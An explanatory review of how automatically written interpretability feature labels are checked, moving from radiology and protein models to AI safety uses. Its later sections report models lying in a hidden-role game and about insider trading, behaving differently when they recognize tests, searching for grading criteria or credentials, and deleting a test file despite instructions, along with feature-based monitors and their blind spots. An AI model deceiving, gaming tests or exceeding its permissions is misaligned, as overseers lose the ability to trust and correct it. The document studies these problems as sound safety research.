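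Radiologists agree much more closely about text. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026), two radiologists checked labels of what reports stated and agreed with a kappa of 0.95. Text-only labeling is appealing partly because experts could quickly settle whether a report mentions an enlarged heart. But they would still be agreeing about the report, and a feature may respond to something else in the X-ray.

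Laboratory measurements can provide ground truth independent of reports and clinicians' opinions. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) uses tissue samples in which researchers had measured gene activity at each location, which reveals the cell types there. It then looks for groups of SAE features that are active in the same places as each of 52 cell types. For hormone-producing cells in the pancreas, the correlation averaged 0.57 across eight pathology networks, compared with 0.09 for networks trained on ordinary photographs. For some immune cells, such as mast cells, even the pathology networks averaged at most 0.04, so a feature labeled "mast cells" would deserve suspicion however well it scored with a language model.

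## Protein features, which few people can read

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long. Biologists write each of the 20 standard amino acids as a letter, so part of a protein might read KQCLKALAYLHSQGVIHRDIKSDSILLAADGRV. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Amino acids that are far apart in the sequence can end up next to each other, for example where several of them hold a zinc ion in place.

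The letters above come from a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. A specialist may recognize "HRD" near the middle as part of the site where the reaction happens. Most people would learn nothing from this string, or from 40 others like it. Even specialists usually look a protein up in a database such as Swiss-Prot, whose curators record what each protein does and which parts are involved.

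Researchers who label protein features give the labeler these database entries too. A language model can interpret this evidence, but the same database may then supply both the label and the information used to test it.

### Labels written from database entries

ESM-2 is a protein language model trained to predict hidden amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024; published in *Nature Methods* in 2025) trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. They first compared the features with 433 kinds of Swiss-Prot annotation, without using a labeler. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched an annotation with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 of a layer's 320 neurons.

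This F1 is lenient about recall. Simon and Zou calculate precision for each amino acid but recall for each annotated region, so a feature that is active on one amino acid in a region of several hundred gets credit for the whole region. One feature is active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. Its ordinary recall is 0.011, and its adjusted recall is 1.0. The adjustment is reasonable because the feature reliably picks out this kind of enzyme, but the label "tyrosine recombinase" doesn't explain why the feature is active only on those two positions.

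Simon and Zou also shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the resulting features matched a biological annotation, but hundreds each matched a single amino acid. A label that only names an amino acid is therefore not evidence that the model has learned any biology, a problem similar to the one Heap and colleagues found with random text models.

Fewer than 20% of features across the layers matched an annotation, so Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write labels for a random sample of 1,200. For each feature, Claude received a table of about 40 proteins with the feature's highest activation in each protein, the positions where the feature was active, and the protein's database entry. Claude then received entries for new proteins and used its label to predict the feature's highest activation in each. The median correlation between the predicted and true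 values was 0.72.

### How much the annotations contribute

When scoring, Claude received entries that gave each protein's name, family, enzyme class and function as well as its sequence. If a label mentions Nudix hydrolases and an entry contains the name "Nudix hydrolase", Claude can predict a high activation without examining the sequence.

The score also doesn't test where in a protein the feature is active. The label for the Nudix feature names the amino acids that bind metal ions, and its correlation is 0.98. A label that named the right family but the wrong part of the protein could have scored just as well.

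The choice of test proteins also makes a high correlation easier to reach. About ten have no activation, ten have an activation between 0.9 and 1, and two fall into each of the nine bands below 0.9. Suppose Claude predicts 1 for the ten strongest proteins and 0 for the rest. If each protein's true activation is in the middle of its band, the correlation is 0.75, even though every prediction for a weak or medium activation is wrong. A scorer that only separated the ten inactive proteins from the others would get 0.71. A scorer could therefore reach the median of 0.72 by doing little more than separating one of these two groups from the rest.

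Simon and Zou found almost no relation between how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot annotation and how well its label predicted activations (a correlation of 0.11). They take this as a sign that Claude can describe features that existing annotations don't capture. But the database entries Claude was given contained much more than the 433 annotations used for matching, so a feature might match none of those annotations and still be easy to predict from a protein's name or family. One feature responds to a structural shape that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate and that occurs in proteins with many different functions. Its label predicted activations less well than the labels for two features tied to specific families, as one would expect if the scores depend partly on database entries.

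Two further tests would show how much the labels add. In the first, Claude would predict activations from the entries, with labels shuffled among features, as in Chen's test on text. In the second, it would predict them from only the correct label and the sequence. The *InterPLM* preprint reports neither test.

Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) gave their scorer even more direct help in *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*. They used GPT-4.1-nano to label every neuron in three versions of ESM-2. Many labels describe properties of the whole protein, such as "negative gravy scores" (GRAVY measures how strongly a protein repels water). The scorer, a smaller model trained for the task, receives the label, the sequence and a list of properties that includes the GRAVY score, so it only has to check whether that score is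 negative to apply the label.

The scorer's prompt also includes the neuron's identification number, so during training the scorer could have learned how a particular neuron behaves without using its label. Banerjee and colleagues use the scores to choose the best of several labels for each neuron, and that choice is less reliable if the scorer can predict the neuron's behavior without the label. They warn that the labels may be too generic or mention properties that aren't there, and recommend that people rate the labels.

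### Why protein scores look better than text scores

The median of 0.72 is much higher than the results for text. In a sample of 400 GPT-2 neurons that Chen reanalyzed, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the true activations. Part of the difference may be real, since SAE features tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but the two tests also measure different things.

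GPT-4 had to predict a value for every token, whereas Claude predicted one value for each protein, so the protein test involves only differences between proteins. Telling passages apart is a different skill from finding the right word within a passage. When Chen compared GPT-4 with a newer scorer, the newer scorer's average correlation was 0.037 higher, and 0.027 of that came from differences between passages.

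Text tests also contain many more inactive items. They usually include the passages that activate a feature most strongly because, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains, a small random sample would probably contain no strong activation for most features. Even in these passages, a feature may be active on only one or two words. *InterPLM*'s test proteins are spread over the whole range of activation, so there is much more variation to predict.

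Protein scores can be high even when the scorer predicts every position, because there are only 20 amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated what a scorer would get by predicting full activation on every copy of one amino acid and none elsewhere. They did this for ten features that respond to an amino acid only in particular surroundings, such as a cysteine that binds zinc. The median correlation was 0.08 on random stretches of protein and 0.47 on the usual mix of strongest and random stretches. The label "cysteine" could therefore score about three times the text average without mentioning zinc.

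### Labels for all 16,384 features of ESMC

ESMC is a newer family of protein language models, whose largest model has 6 billion parameters. An SAE for this model has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at each position. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* calls the labels "agent-generated", and they are available through the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of GPT-5 agents wrote a description for every feature. They also sorted the features into 14 categories, placing 2,984 under sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 under catalysis.

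The overview doesn't report how accurate the descriptions are, how anyone checked them, or what evidence the agents received. Labeling every feature doesn't by itself show success, because a language model can nearly always produce a description. For example, GPT-4o labeled almost all of MAIRA-2's features, but only 1.8% of the features got a label that scored well.

Hu and colleagues used the ESMC features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes. A simple classifier was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard search for similar sequences. This shows that the activations contain information about enzyme function, but it doesn't test the feature labels. The classifier used only activations, so shuffling the feature labels would not have changed its accuracy.

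Their next analysis provides some indirect support for the labels. They looked for the features whose activity was most informative about each broad type of enzyme, and then read the labels. The most informative feature for hydrolases, which use water to split molecules, has a label about the "catalytic triad", three amino acids that carry out the reaction in many of these enzymes. Random labels would rarely fit so well. But Hu and colleagues discuss only a few of the most informative features, and even the hydrolase feature removes at most 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. A match in enzyme type also doesn't show that the feature tracks the triad itself, because a label based on the names and functions of the proteins that activate the feature most strongly might match too.

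*RumiFold* (2026), which adapts a language model to predict protein structures, has a stricter rule for labels. A feature gets a label only if it predicts a Swiss-Prot annotation on new proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size. In one version of the model, 13.7% of features passed, compared with 1.1% in the untrained SAE, which suggests that roughly one label in twelve may be due to chance. The other 86% of features have no label, though some may respond to real patterns that nobody has annotated.

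### Known-answer controls for the judge

Jedryszek and Crook studied Boltz-1, an open model that predicts proteins' three-dimensional structure. They took an existing SAE with 2,048 features for a middle layer and sampled 150 features that activated fairly rarely, of which 141 were suitable for testing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in an intruder test. Each test gave it five stretches of 33 amino acids with the active positions marked, along with protein names and nearby Swiss-Prot annotations.

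The researchers checked the judge on 20 features that each respond to one known amino acid. Picking the odd one out should be easy for these features, because the marked letters are mostly the same in four of the five stretches. With a limit of 16 output tokens, the judge's accuracy was 0.17, slightly below the chance level of 0.20. When the limit was raised to 512, accuracy rose to 0.97.

Sixteen tokens were too few for the judge to reason and give a final answer, and the software that extracted the answer couldn't handle other formats. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.86 under the same limit because it tended to reply with just a number. With the larger token limit, all three Claude models tested scored 0.96 or 0.97. Rewording the prompt had a much smaller effect, and accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.97.

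Jedryszek and Crook built this control only because nearly every feature scored close to chance in an early pilot. Without the control, they could have concluded that the features had no consistent patterns. If they had published that conclusion, readers would have found it hard to question, since few of them could find the patterns in the sequences themselves.

When all five stretches came from different features, so that there was nothing to find, the judge failed as it should, with an accuracy of 0.17 even with the larger allowance. These controls show that the judge can recognize a shared amino acid, but not that it can recognize a binding site or a structural shape, because none of the 20 known features requires that. On six features chosen because they matched structural or functional annotations, its accuracy was only 0.48, and the three on which it did best were mostly active on a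 single amino acid.

### A rule that only compares letters

Of the 141 features, 17 passed the test, which required an accuracy of at least 50%. To find out what the judge was responding to, Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that picks the intruder by comparing only the marked amino acids. It ignores their surroundings, the protein's name and the annotations. Over all 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3% of the time and the judge 34.3%. The rule's small lead is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points). Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

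Equal scores don't prove that the judge used the same method, so the researchers looked at 150 trials in which the intruder shared its most common marked amino acid with the other four stretches. A judge that understood binding sites could still have found the intruder from its surroundings. Claude was right in 15.3% of these trials, no better than guessing, and in 34.6% of the other trials for the same features.

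The prompt may have contributed, because it told the judge to look for a shared amino acid before anything more complex. A different prompt might bring out more knowledge of biology. As the test stands, a pass mostly means that a feature prefers certain amino acids. This preference can be real, but features of a shuffled protein model have it too.

The marks can also reveal the answer, as Chen found for text. The four genuine stretches are centered on a strong activation, so their middle position is normally marked. If the researchers had placed the intruder's marks at random, choosing the stretch with an unmarked center would have been right 80.4% of the time. They instead copied a real pattern of marks from another stretch for the same feature, which reduced the accuracy of a rule based only on the marks' positions to 20.4%. The number of marks remained a small cue and added about three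 percentage points to the judge's accuracy.

The rule's success suggested an easy way to choose features for testing, which is to keep those with the same amino acid in at least half of their active positions. This filter keeps 25 of the 141 features, including 14 of the 17 that the judge passed. The researchers had originally tested a different filter, which keeps features that reappear in an SAE retrained from a different random start. It kept nine of the 17 but discarded four of the five that marked specific functional sites. The amino-acid filter kept four of those five.

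However, the researchers tested the filter on the same 141 features in which they had noticed the amino-acid pattern. The judge was also biased toward amino acids, so a filter based on amino acids was bound to agree with it. Jedryszek and Crook leave open whether the filter finds interpretable features or just the ones this judge can handle.

### Turning a label into a prediction

A separate call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a label for each feature, and the judge never received it. The researchers split each label into testable claims. For example, they split "Zinc coordination (His/Cys ligands)" into the claim that the feature is active on histidine or cysteine and the claim that it is active where those amino acids bind zinc. They matched each claim to an annotation by hand before calculating any results.

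Checking the first claim requires only the sequence. If histidine and cysteine make up about 4% of all positions but 100% of the positions where the feature is active, they are about 23 times as common there as in the data overall. The amino-acid claims held for all 17 features, with enrichments between 6.1 and 84.9. This was expected because the labeler received the marked letters.

Claims about context are harder to get right. One of the 17 labels made none. Of the other 16, 11 held, meaning that the 95% interval for the enrichment lay entirely above 1. Some examples show how differently a label can pass or fail:

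| Label | Enrichment of the amino acid | Enrichment of the context (95% interval) | Does the context hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif of kinases | 39.7 | 114 (68–178) | Yes |
| Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc | 22.8 | 13.0 (9.2–18.1) | Yes |
| Glycine in loops | 14.6 | 1.13 (1.07–1.19) | Yes |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 18.2 | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | No |
| Tyrosine next to disordered regions | 35.4 | 1.29 (0.27–2.76) | No |

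The kinase label describes a feature that is active on the middle H of the sequence at the start of this section. The feature was active on nine of the 23 HRD motifs in the data and, in the proteins that contain one, on no other histidine. The glycine label passed too, but its context adds little, since about 68% of the glycines that activate the feature are in loops, compared with 60% of all glycines.

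The proline label is clearly wrong about context. The feature is active on 86.5% of all prolines, so it can hardly be specific to those at structural boundaries. The tyrosine label may still be right, because only four active positions fell within the claimed context, and another failed label had only seven. A failed test can therefore mean that the claim is false or that the data are too sparse to support it.

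The labeler seems to have added unnecessary context to simple features. Only two of its six claims about context held for features that respond to an amino acid in many settings, compared with nine of ten for features restricted to particular settings. The prompt's instruction to prefer "mechanistic explanations over surface observations" may have encouraged this. For the proline feature, the surface observation was correct but the mechanistic explanation was wrong.

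### Matching the background

The enrichments for context depend on what counts as the background. Jedryszek and Crook compare active amino acids with others of the same kind:

enrichment = (share of active histidines and cysteines at zinc sites) / (share of all histidines and cysteines at zinc sites)

For the zinc feature in the table, the first share is 70% and the second is about 5.4%, so the enrichment is 13. If the researchers had compared the feature with all amino acids instead, the second share would have been less than 1%, because most amino acids rarely bind zinc, and the enrichment would have been about 79.

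The larger number counts the feature's preference for histidine and cysteine twice, since that preference already brings the feature closer to zinc sites. The problem is clearest for a hypothetical feature that is active on every histidine and cysteine, whether or not zinc is nearby.

| Feature | Active positions at zinc sites | Compared with all amino acids | Compared with histidine and cysteine |
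|---|---|---|---|
| The feature labeled as binding zinc | 70% | 79 | 13 |
| Active on every histidine and cysteine | 5.4% | 6 | 1 |

The imaginary feature seems to be a zinc detector when the background is wrong, but with the right background its enrichment is 1, which correctly shows that it has no preference for zinc. Choosing the right background has the same purpose as using flat statements as negatives for a feature that responds to rising pitch.

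The baseline can be matched more closely for two other zinc features, whose labels mention only cysteine. Cysteines bind zinc more often than histidines do, so comparing against cysteine alone lowers the enrichments of these features from 10.8 to 6.9 and from 8.9 to 6.2. These are still high enough to support both labels.

The same issue affects RNA, a related molecule made of four kinds of unit instead of 20 amino acids. In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) had GPT-5 label features from short sequences and annotations of their structure. One label is "Poly-G [S] Stem helix", because the feature responds to runs of the unit G and about 55% of its active positions lie in stems, where the molecule pairs with itself. To judge this label, a reader needs to know how many G units lie in stems overall, since 55% would be barely worth mentioning if half of them did, but strong evidence for a link to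 stems if only a tenth did.

### How independent the database is

The labeler in the Boltz-1 study received some Swiss-Prot annotations, so it might have copied a claim from the same entries that later confirmed it. To check, Jedryszek and Crook removed every protein the labeler had received and repeated the tests, and no result changed. They then removed all proteins from which they had taken an example for the feature, including examples the labeler never received. Eight of the 11 successful context claims still held. Two became untestable because too few active positions remained, and the interval for the third now included 1.

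Removing a protein doesn't remove its close relatives, though. Curators often transfer annotations between proteins with similar sequences, so the remaining entries aren't completely new evidence. Some structural annotations also came from running software on structures that Boltz-1 had predicted. If Boltz-1 predicts a loop where the real protein has none, both the feature and the annotation could reflect that mistake. The phoneme alignments used for speech features don't have this weakness, because neither of the speech models under study produced them.

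The labeler had a useful hint for the kinase label, an annotation for the amino acid that carries out the reaction, two positions after the histidine. The researchers tested the label against the letters HRD instead of that annotation, so the test was sound. But the labeler might not have recognized the motif without the hint, and it would have no such help with a motif that nobody had annotated.

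### What database checks cannot settle

That matters because researchers hope to find patterns in protein models that biologists don't yet know about. Four of the Boltz-1 labels contain claims that went untested because the study had no matching annotation. The most common was that an amino acid lies in a cell membrane. Kim and Nam are similarly cautious about RNA. They consider comparison with known annotations the most reliable way to interpret a feature. Without it, they write, a feature might reflect a meaningful motif, something that merely accompanies one, or noise.

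A mismatch with the database doesn't prove an error either. Simon and Zou found a protein that strongly activated the Nudix feature but had no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the motif. Public reviewers on PREreview asked whether an ordinary search for similar sequences would also have found the missing annotation. If so, the example supports the label but not the idea that features reveal something new. For another feature, Simon and Zou used the annotated binding sites of one protein to suggest sites in proteins without such annotations, but they say these suggestions need further validation.

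Human experts could catch some labeling errors that the annotations don't cover, but no people assessed the features in the Boltz-1 study. All 5,640 automatic intruder trials cost $28.76, and Jedryszek and Crook estimate about $420 for the whole SAE. Matching each claim with an annotation still required manual work, and testing new claims in the laboratory would cost far more.

Annotations also can't show whether a model uses a feature. The zinc features are active at zinc sites, but Boltz-1 might predict the same structures without them. Jedryszek and Crook point out that only an intervention in the model could settle this.

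Simon and Zou tried such an intervention on ESM-2. Collagen, the main protein in connective tissue, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features respond to this pattern. They increased these features on a single glycine and found that ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. In longer sequences, the effect continued through several repeats and gradually weakened. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position the researchers changed. This is good evidence that ESM-2 can use the first three features as their labels suggest, at least in the few short sequences tested. Most biological claims don't have such a simple outcome to measure.

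Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 proteins while strengthening neurons whose labels mention zinc fingers, small structures in which cysteines and histidines hold a zinc ion. One of the 100 contained the complete sequence pattern. This is weak evidence, because 100 random sequences of 75 amino acids would include at least one match about a quarter of the time if all 20 amino acids were equally common. A match would be much rarer with the amino acid frequencies of natural proteins. Their energy calculations also suggest that this protein would not fold.

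Banerjee and colleagues got mixed results for simpler properties. Strengthening neurons labeled for high or low molecular weight moved the weight of the generated proteins in the expected direction, while strengthening randomly chosen neurons had no consistent effect. But when they reversed the intervention, both the "high" and "low" neurons increased the weight, which is the opposite of what the label predicts for the "high" neurons.

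## Feature labels used as evidence about safety

Some researchers and AI developers use feature labels to judge whether a language model is lying or has recognized a test. Anyone can read the examples that activate a feature, but reading them doesn't reveal whether the model represents its own statements as false. A label such as "deception" can fit every example and still mislead someone who uses the feature to check a model for lies.

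### Deception features that stayed inactive

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe such a failure in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which side they are on. The model receives a prepared transcript of five rounds in which it secretly leads the smaller side. In the sixth round, the other players ask which side it is on. It wins if they elect it president, which they are unlikely to do if it tells the truth. The rules forbid lying, but the new president can pardon a liar. The prompt also includes an instruction to play ruthlessly.

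All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, too few to estimate how often it lies reliably. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. They searched the automatic labels for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood", and checked whether the features they found were active when the model lied.

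| Feature | Label | Activity during lies |
|---|---|---|
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |

The result was similar for transcripts from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid insider trading from its managers.

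DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often each feature was active, what cutoff they used, or what happened when models answered honestly. Without honest answers for comparison, even feature 5665 is hard to interpret, because a game about hidden roles might activate a "secrecy" feature whether or not the model lies.

They also steered more than 100 hand-picked features in another model, Llama 3.3 70B, using an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. Turning any single deception feature all the way down didn't stop the model from lying. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least one concrete topic.

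The appendix lists three exceptions. Turning down three features together occasionally prevented lying but made the output much less coherent. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie where it otherwise didn't. So at least one feature with a deception label did affect lying, and one with a grammar label also affected honesty.

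### What the unlabeled activations showed

In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. They compared responses in which the model made the trade with responses in which it refused. Plots of SAE activations separated the two groups, even with an SAE whose 65,000 features had no labels. The researchers conclude that activations as a whole can carry information about risky behavior that individual labels don't capture.

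The plots may only reflect whether a response contains the text of a trade order. In a second SAE, which did have labels, the features that differed most included "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains quantities and trading commands, and a refusal usually doesn't. A search for those words might have separated the responses just as well.

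The experiment compares trading with refusing, not lying with telling the truth, so it doesn't show that unlabeled activations detect the lies that the labeled features missed. DeLeeuw and colleagues also report no test on new prompts, so it is unclear how well the activations would separate trading from refusing on those prompts.

### Possible reasons for the inactivity

The labels may describe writing about deception rather than deception by the model. A labeler shown passages from novels and news reports could reasonably write "deception and betrayal". In the game, a typical lie is a confident statement such as "I am a Liberal", which contains no words about deceit. An ordinary detection test would miss the problem because its positive examples resemble the passages the labeler saw.

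The search may also have found the wrong features. If a feature tracks lies but its label is "confident statements about oneself", a search for "deception" won't find it. The SAE may have no such feature, or, as DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest, the model may represent deception across many features.

Bluffing in a game may also differ from other kinds of deception. The prompt told the model to win a game in which lying is a normal tactic, so the model may have represented its answer as part of a role. If so, the result would be weak evidence about a model that hides a mistake from its user.

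The choice of model matters too. GPT-4 wrote the lies in the stock-trading transcripts that Gemma processed, so there was no reason to expect a feature for Gemma's own dishonesty to be active. The steering experiment used Llama, so it did not test any of the inactive Gemma features.

Averaging feature activations over a whole conversation can also hide a signal. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* examines a model deliberately trained to deceive. It identifies 43 features whose activity differed between responses that concealed something and responses that confessed, after a strict correction for testing many features. The differences appeared when researchers analyzed the model's responses alone, but not when they averaged over whole conversations. If a feature is active on only 50 tokens of a 3,000-token conversation, its average over the whole conversation is 60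 times smaller than its average over those 50 tokens.

Comparing two matched versions of the game could narrow down the reasons. The model would say it is a Liberal in both versions, truthfully in one and falsely in the other. Features that activate differently between the two might track lies, whatever their labels.

### What an inactive feature shows

How much an inactive feature should reassure anyone depends on how many lies it normally catches. Let p be the probability of deception before checking the feature, s the share of deceptive conversations in which the feature is active, and f the share of honest conversations in which it is active by mistake. If the feature is inactive, Bayes' rule gives

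P(deception | inactive) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are deceptive, and two features each have a 5% false-alarm rate. A feature that catches 30% of deceptive conversations stays inactive in 70 of them and in 855 honest ones, so its inactivity lowers the probability of deception only from 10% to 7.6% (70/925). A feature that catches 95% stays inactive in only five deceptive conversations, so its inactivity lowers the probability to 0.6%.

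| Share of deception the feature catches | Probability of deception if inactive | Probability of deception if active |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

A feature that catches 30% of deception can thus be useful for finding suspicious conversations but nearly useless for clearing a model of suspicion.

An inactive feature is even less reassuring when its label may be wrong. Suppose the label on the feature with the 95% catch rate has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the feature is active in only 5% of deceptive conversations, the same rate as in honest ones. The expected catch rate drops to 77%, and the probability of deception when the feature is inactive rises to 2.6%, more than four times the earlier figure.

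Checking several features helps only if they miss different cases. If four features each catch 30% of deception, their misses and false alarms are independent, and all four are inactive, the probability of deception falls to 3.2%. If all four respond only to stories about betrayal, they will miss the same lies, and the probability stays near 7.6%.

Estimating what share of lies a feature catches requires known examples of the kind of lie that matters, and can't be done from the feature's label alone. *The Secret Agenda* tried to supply such examples for one game.

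### Labels in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card

AI developers publish system cards to report how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, uses labeled features to examine whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized tests. The model never misbehaved in 100 artificial scenarios designed to tempt it into wrongdoing, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

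Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer of the model and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Four features of interest had become more active on the tests. Their labels were "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The researchers had read examples that activated each feature and the words that it promotes. For the first feature, those words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

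A language model wrote most of the labels, and people replaced some of them. Anthropic marks the replacements in a table of the ten features that grew most on each of six datasets. People wrote the labels for 13 of the 60 entries, and those 13 involve only five features, including the four of interest. The card shows selected examples for those four, but only a label for most other entries in the table.

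None of the four labels mentions a test, so linking them to test awareness is a further inference. Anthropic checked it by steering the model, suppressing these four features, six others, and four directions obtained by comparing prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Every suppression made the model mention tests less often, and some also led to misconduct, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no misconduct, so a disturbance of this size isn't enough on its own to cause it.

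The steering shows that the "fake or suspicious" feature affects the model's behavior, but not necessarily for the reason Anthropic gives. The scenarios involve real wrongdoing, such as deleting audit evidence. A model that is less sensitive to signs of fraud might go along with the wrongdoing without changing its estimate of whether the scenario is a test. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine test awareness with ethical behavior, but considers this less likely because the examples and contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. Misconduct also rose when the researchers suppressed a direction derived from prompts about testing, which supports Anthropic's interpretation.

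Anthropic reports other limits. The researchers chose steering strengths by trial and error, and the effect depended on the test. Suppressing the features led to misconduct in a few percent of cases in scenarios about sabotaging research, and in no cases in scenarios about financial crimes. Without steering, the features only weakly predicted when an earlier version of the model would misbehave.

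The card also reports that the comparison found "no deception or secrecy-related features". This supports the view that the model wasn't trying to fool its testers, but Anthropic calls the experiments "far from airtight". The search covered features whose activity changed during training, so it could miss a deception feature that was already active in the early version. It could also miss one with a misleading label. Anthropic also doesn't report how much known deception such a search would catch, which is needed to tell 7.6% from 0.6%.

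The steering result didn't fully carry over to a later model. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that similar steering made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but had little effect on misconduct. Hua suggests that Anthropic's changes to training made the model rely less on thoughts of being tested, but he would trust the result more if steering had removed all mentions of tests. A reply objects that steering until none remain could also suppress other traits, such as the willingness to say controversial things, while leaving the model's unspoken awareness of being tested intact.

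### A monitor built from features

By April 2026, Anthropic was using features to monitor training on a large scale. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated pipeline that writes pairs of texts differing in a concept such as deception. Researchers select features whose activity differs within the pairs, instead of searching for features by label. They flag a training transcript if a selected feature's highest activation is in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude groups the flagged transcripts and removes groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People review the groups that seem most concerning.

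This filtering addresses the difference between writing about deception and deceiving. It is also necessary because each feature's top-1% cutoff flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If 50 features raised flags independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one, so a flag is only a reason to read the transcript. The filter can't recover anything the features missed, and Anthropic doesn't report how many known cases of deception the monitor catches.

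In one flagged episode, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria. A reader can verify the search from the transcript without relying on the label. The interpretation of another episode depends more on a label. The model had to delete some files but lacked a tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model considered this workaround. In discussing the risks of training on such an episode, Anthropic describes the restriction as one that the model "internally represents as morally wrong" to ignore. The published figure includes some of the feature's activating examples, but Anthropic reports no steering test for it in the text. The feature might instead respond to the language of apologies or to any awkward workaround.

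Anthropic's steering experiments sometimes gave surprising results. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it hadn't received. Strengthening a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" made this less likely, because the model more often refused to continue. Weakening the feature also made the search less likely, but because the model worked on the task by ordinary means instead. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and its bad connotations. A label that names only the action would lead people to expect that strengthening the feature makes the action more likely. The same complication affects *The Secret Agenda*, since a feature can represent deception accurately without controlling whether the model deceives.

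### Descriptions written directly from activations

Anthropic also used a tool that doesn't need a list of labeled features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns a single token's activations h into a description z. A second copy, the reconstructor, uses only the description to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average error

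L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The published versions recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The verbalizer starts by learning from summaries that Claude wrote, which helps keep the descriptions readable.

This formula doesn't reward true statements, so a false detail can survive if it helps the reconstructor or does no harm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the descriptions make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which training doesn't reduce. Broad themes are more reliable than details. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might correctly mention a dynasty but invent a source. Claims that recur across neighboring tokens are also more often true. These checks only cover claims about the text, which anyone can read, so they don't show how often claims about the model's beliefs are true.

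To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's response. A grading model classifies whether each description refers to an evaluation, and they count the whole transcript as aware if at least one does. On 186 descriptions, the grader agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the grader reliably detects when a description mentions a test, but not that the description is correct.

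The researchers do not treat the resulting rates as literal measures of belief. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions reflected the topic, much as a deception feature may respond to a story about betrayal. The method also misses cases. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it found less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed.

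Comparisons between conditions are more convincing. Measured test awareness was higher on tests than in ordinary use. It rose or fell as expected when the researchers steered the model toward or away from test awareness, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

Anthropic used such descriptions to estimate how often Mythos Preview was aware of being tested during its behavioral tests. It found signs of awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In ordinary programming sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. A separate probe, built from contrasting prompts, agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Steering the model against test awareness moderately increased misconduct. Anthropic compared this effect with that of steering along unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving.

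In one training episode, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. Descriptions of about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader, but no SAE feature indicated awareness of one. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suggested that the SAE was too small to contain the right feature. That is reasonable, but the same explanation could apply whenever a search finds no deception feature, as happened with Sonnet 4.5.

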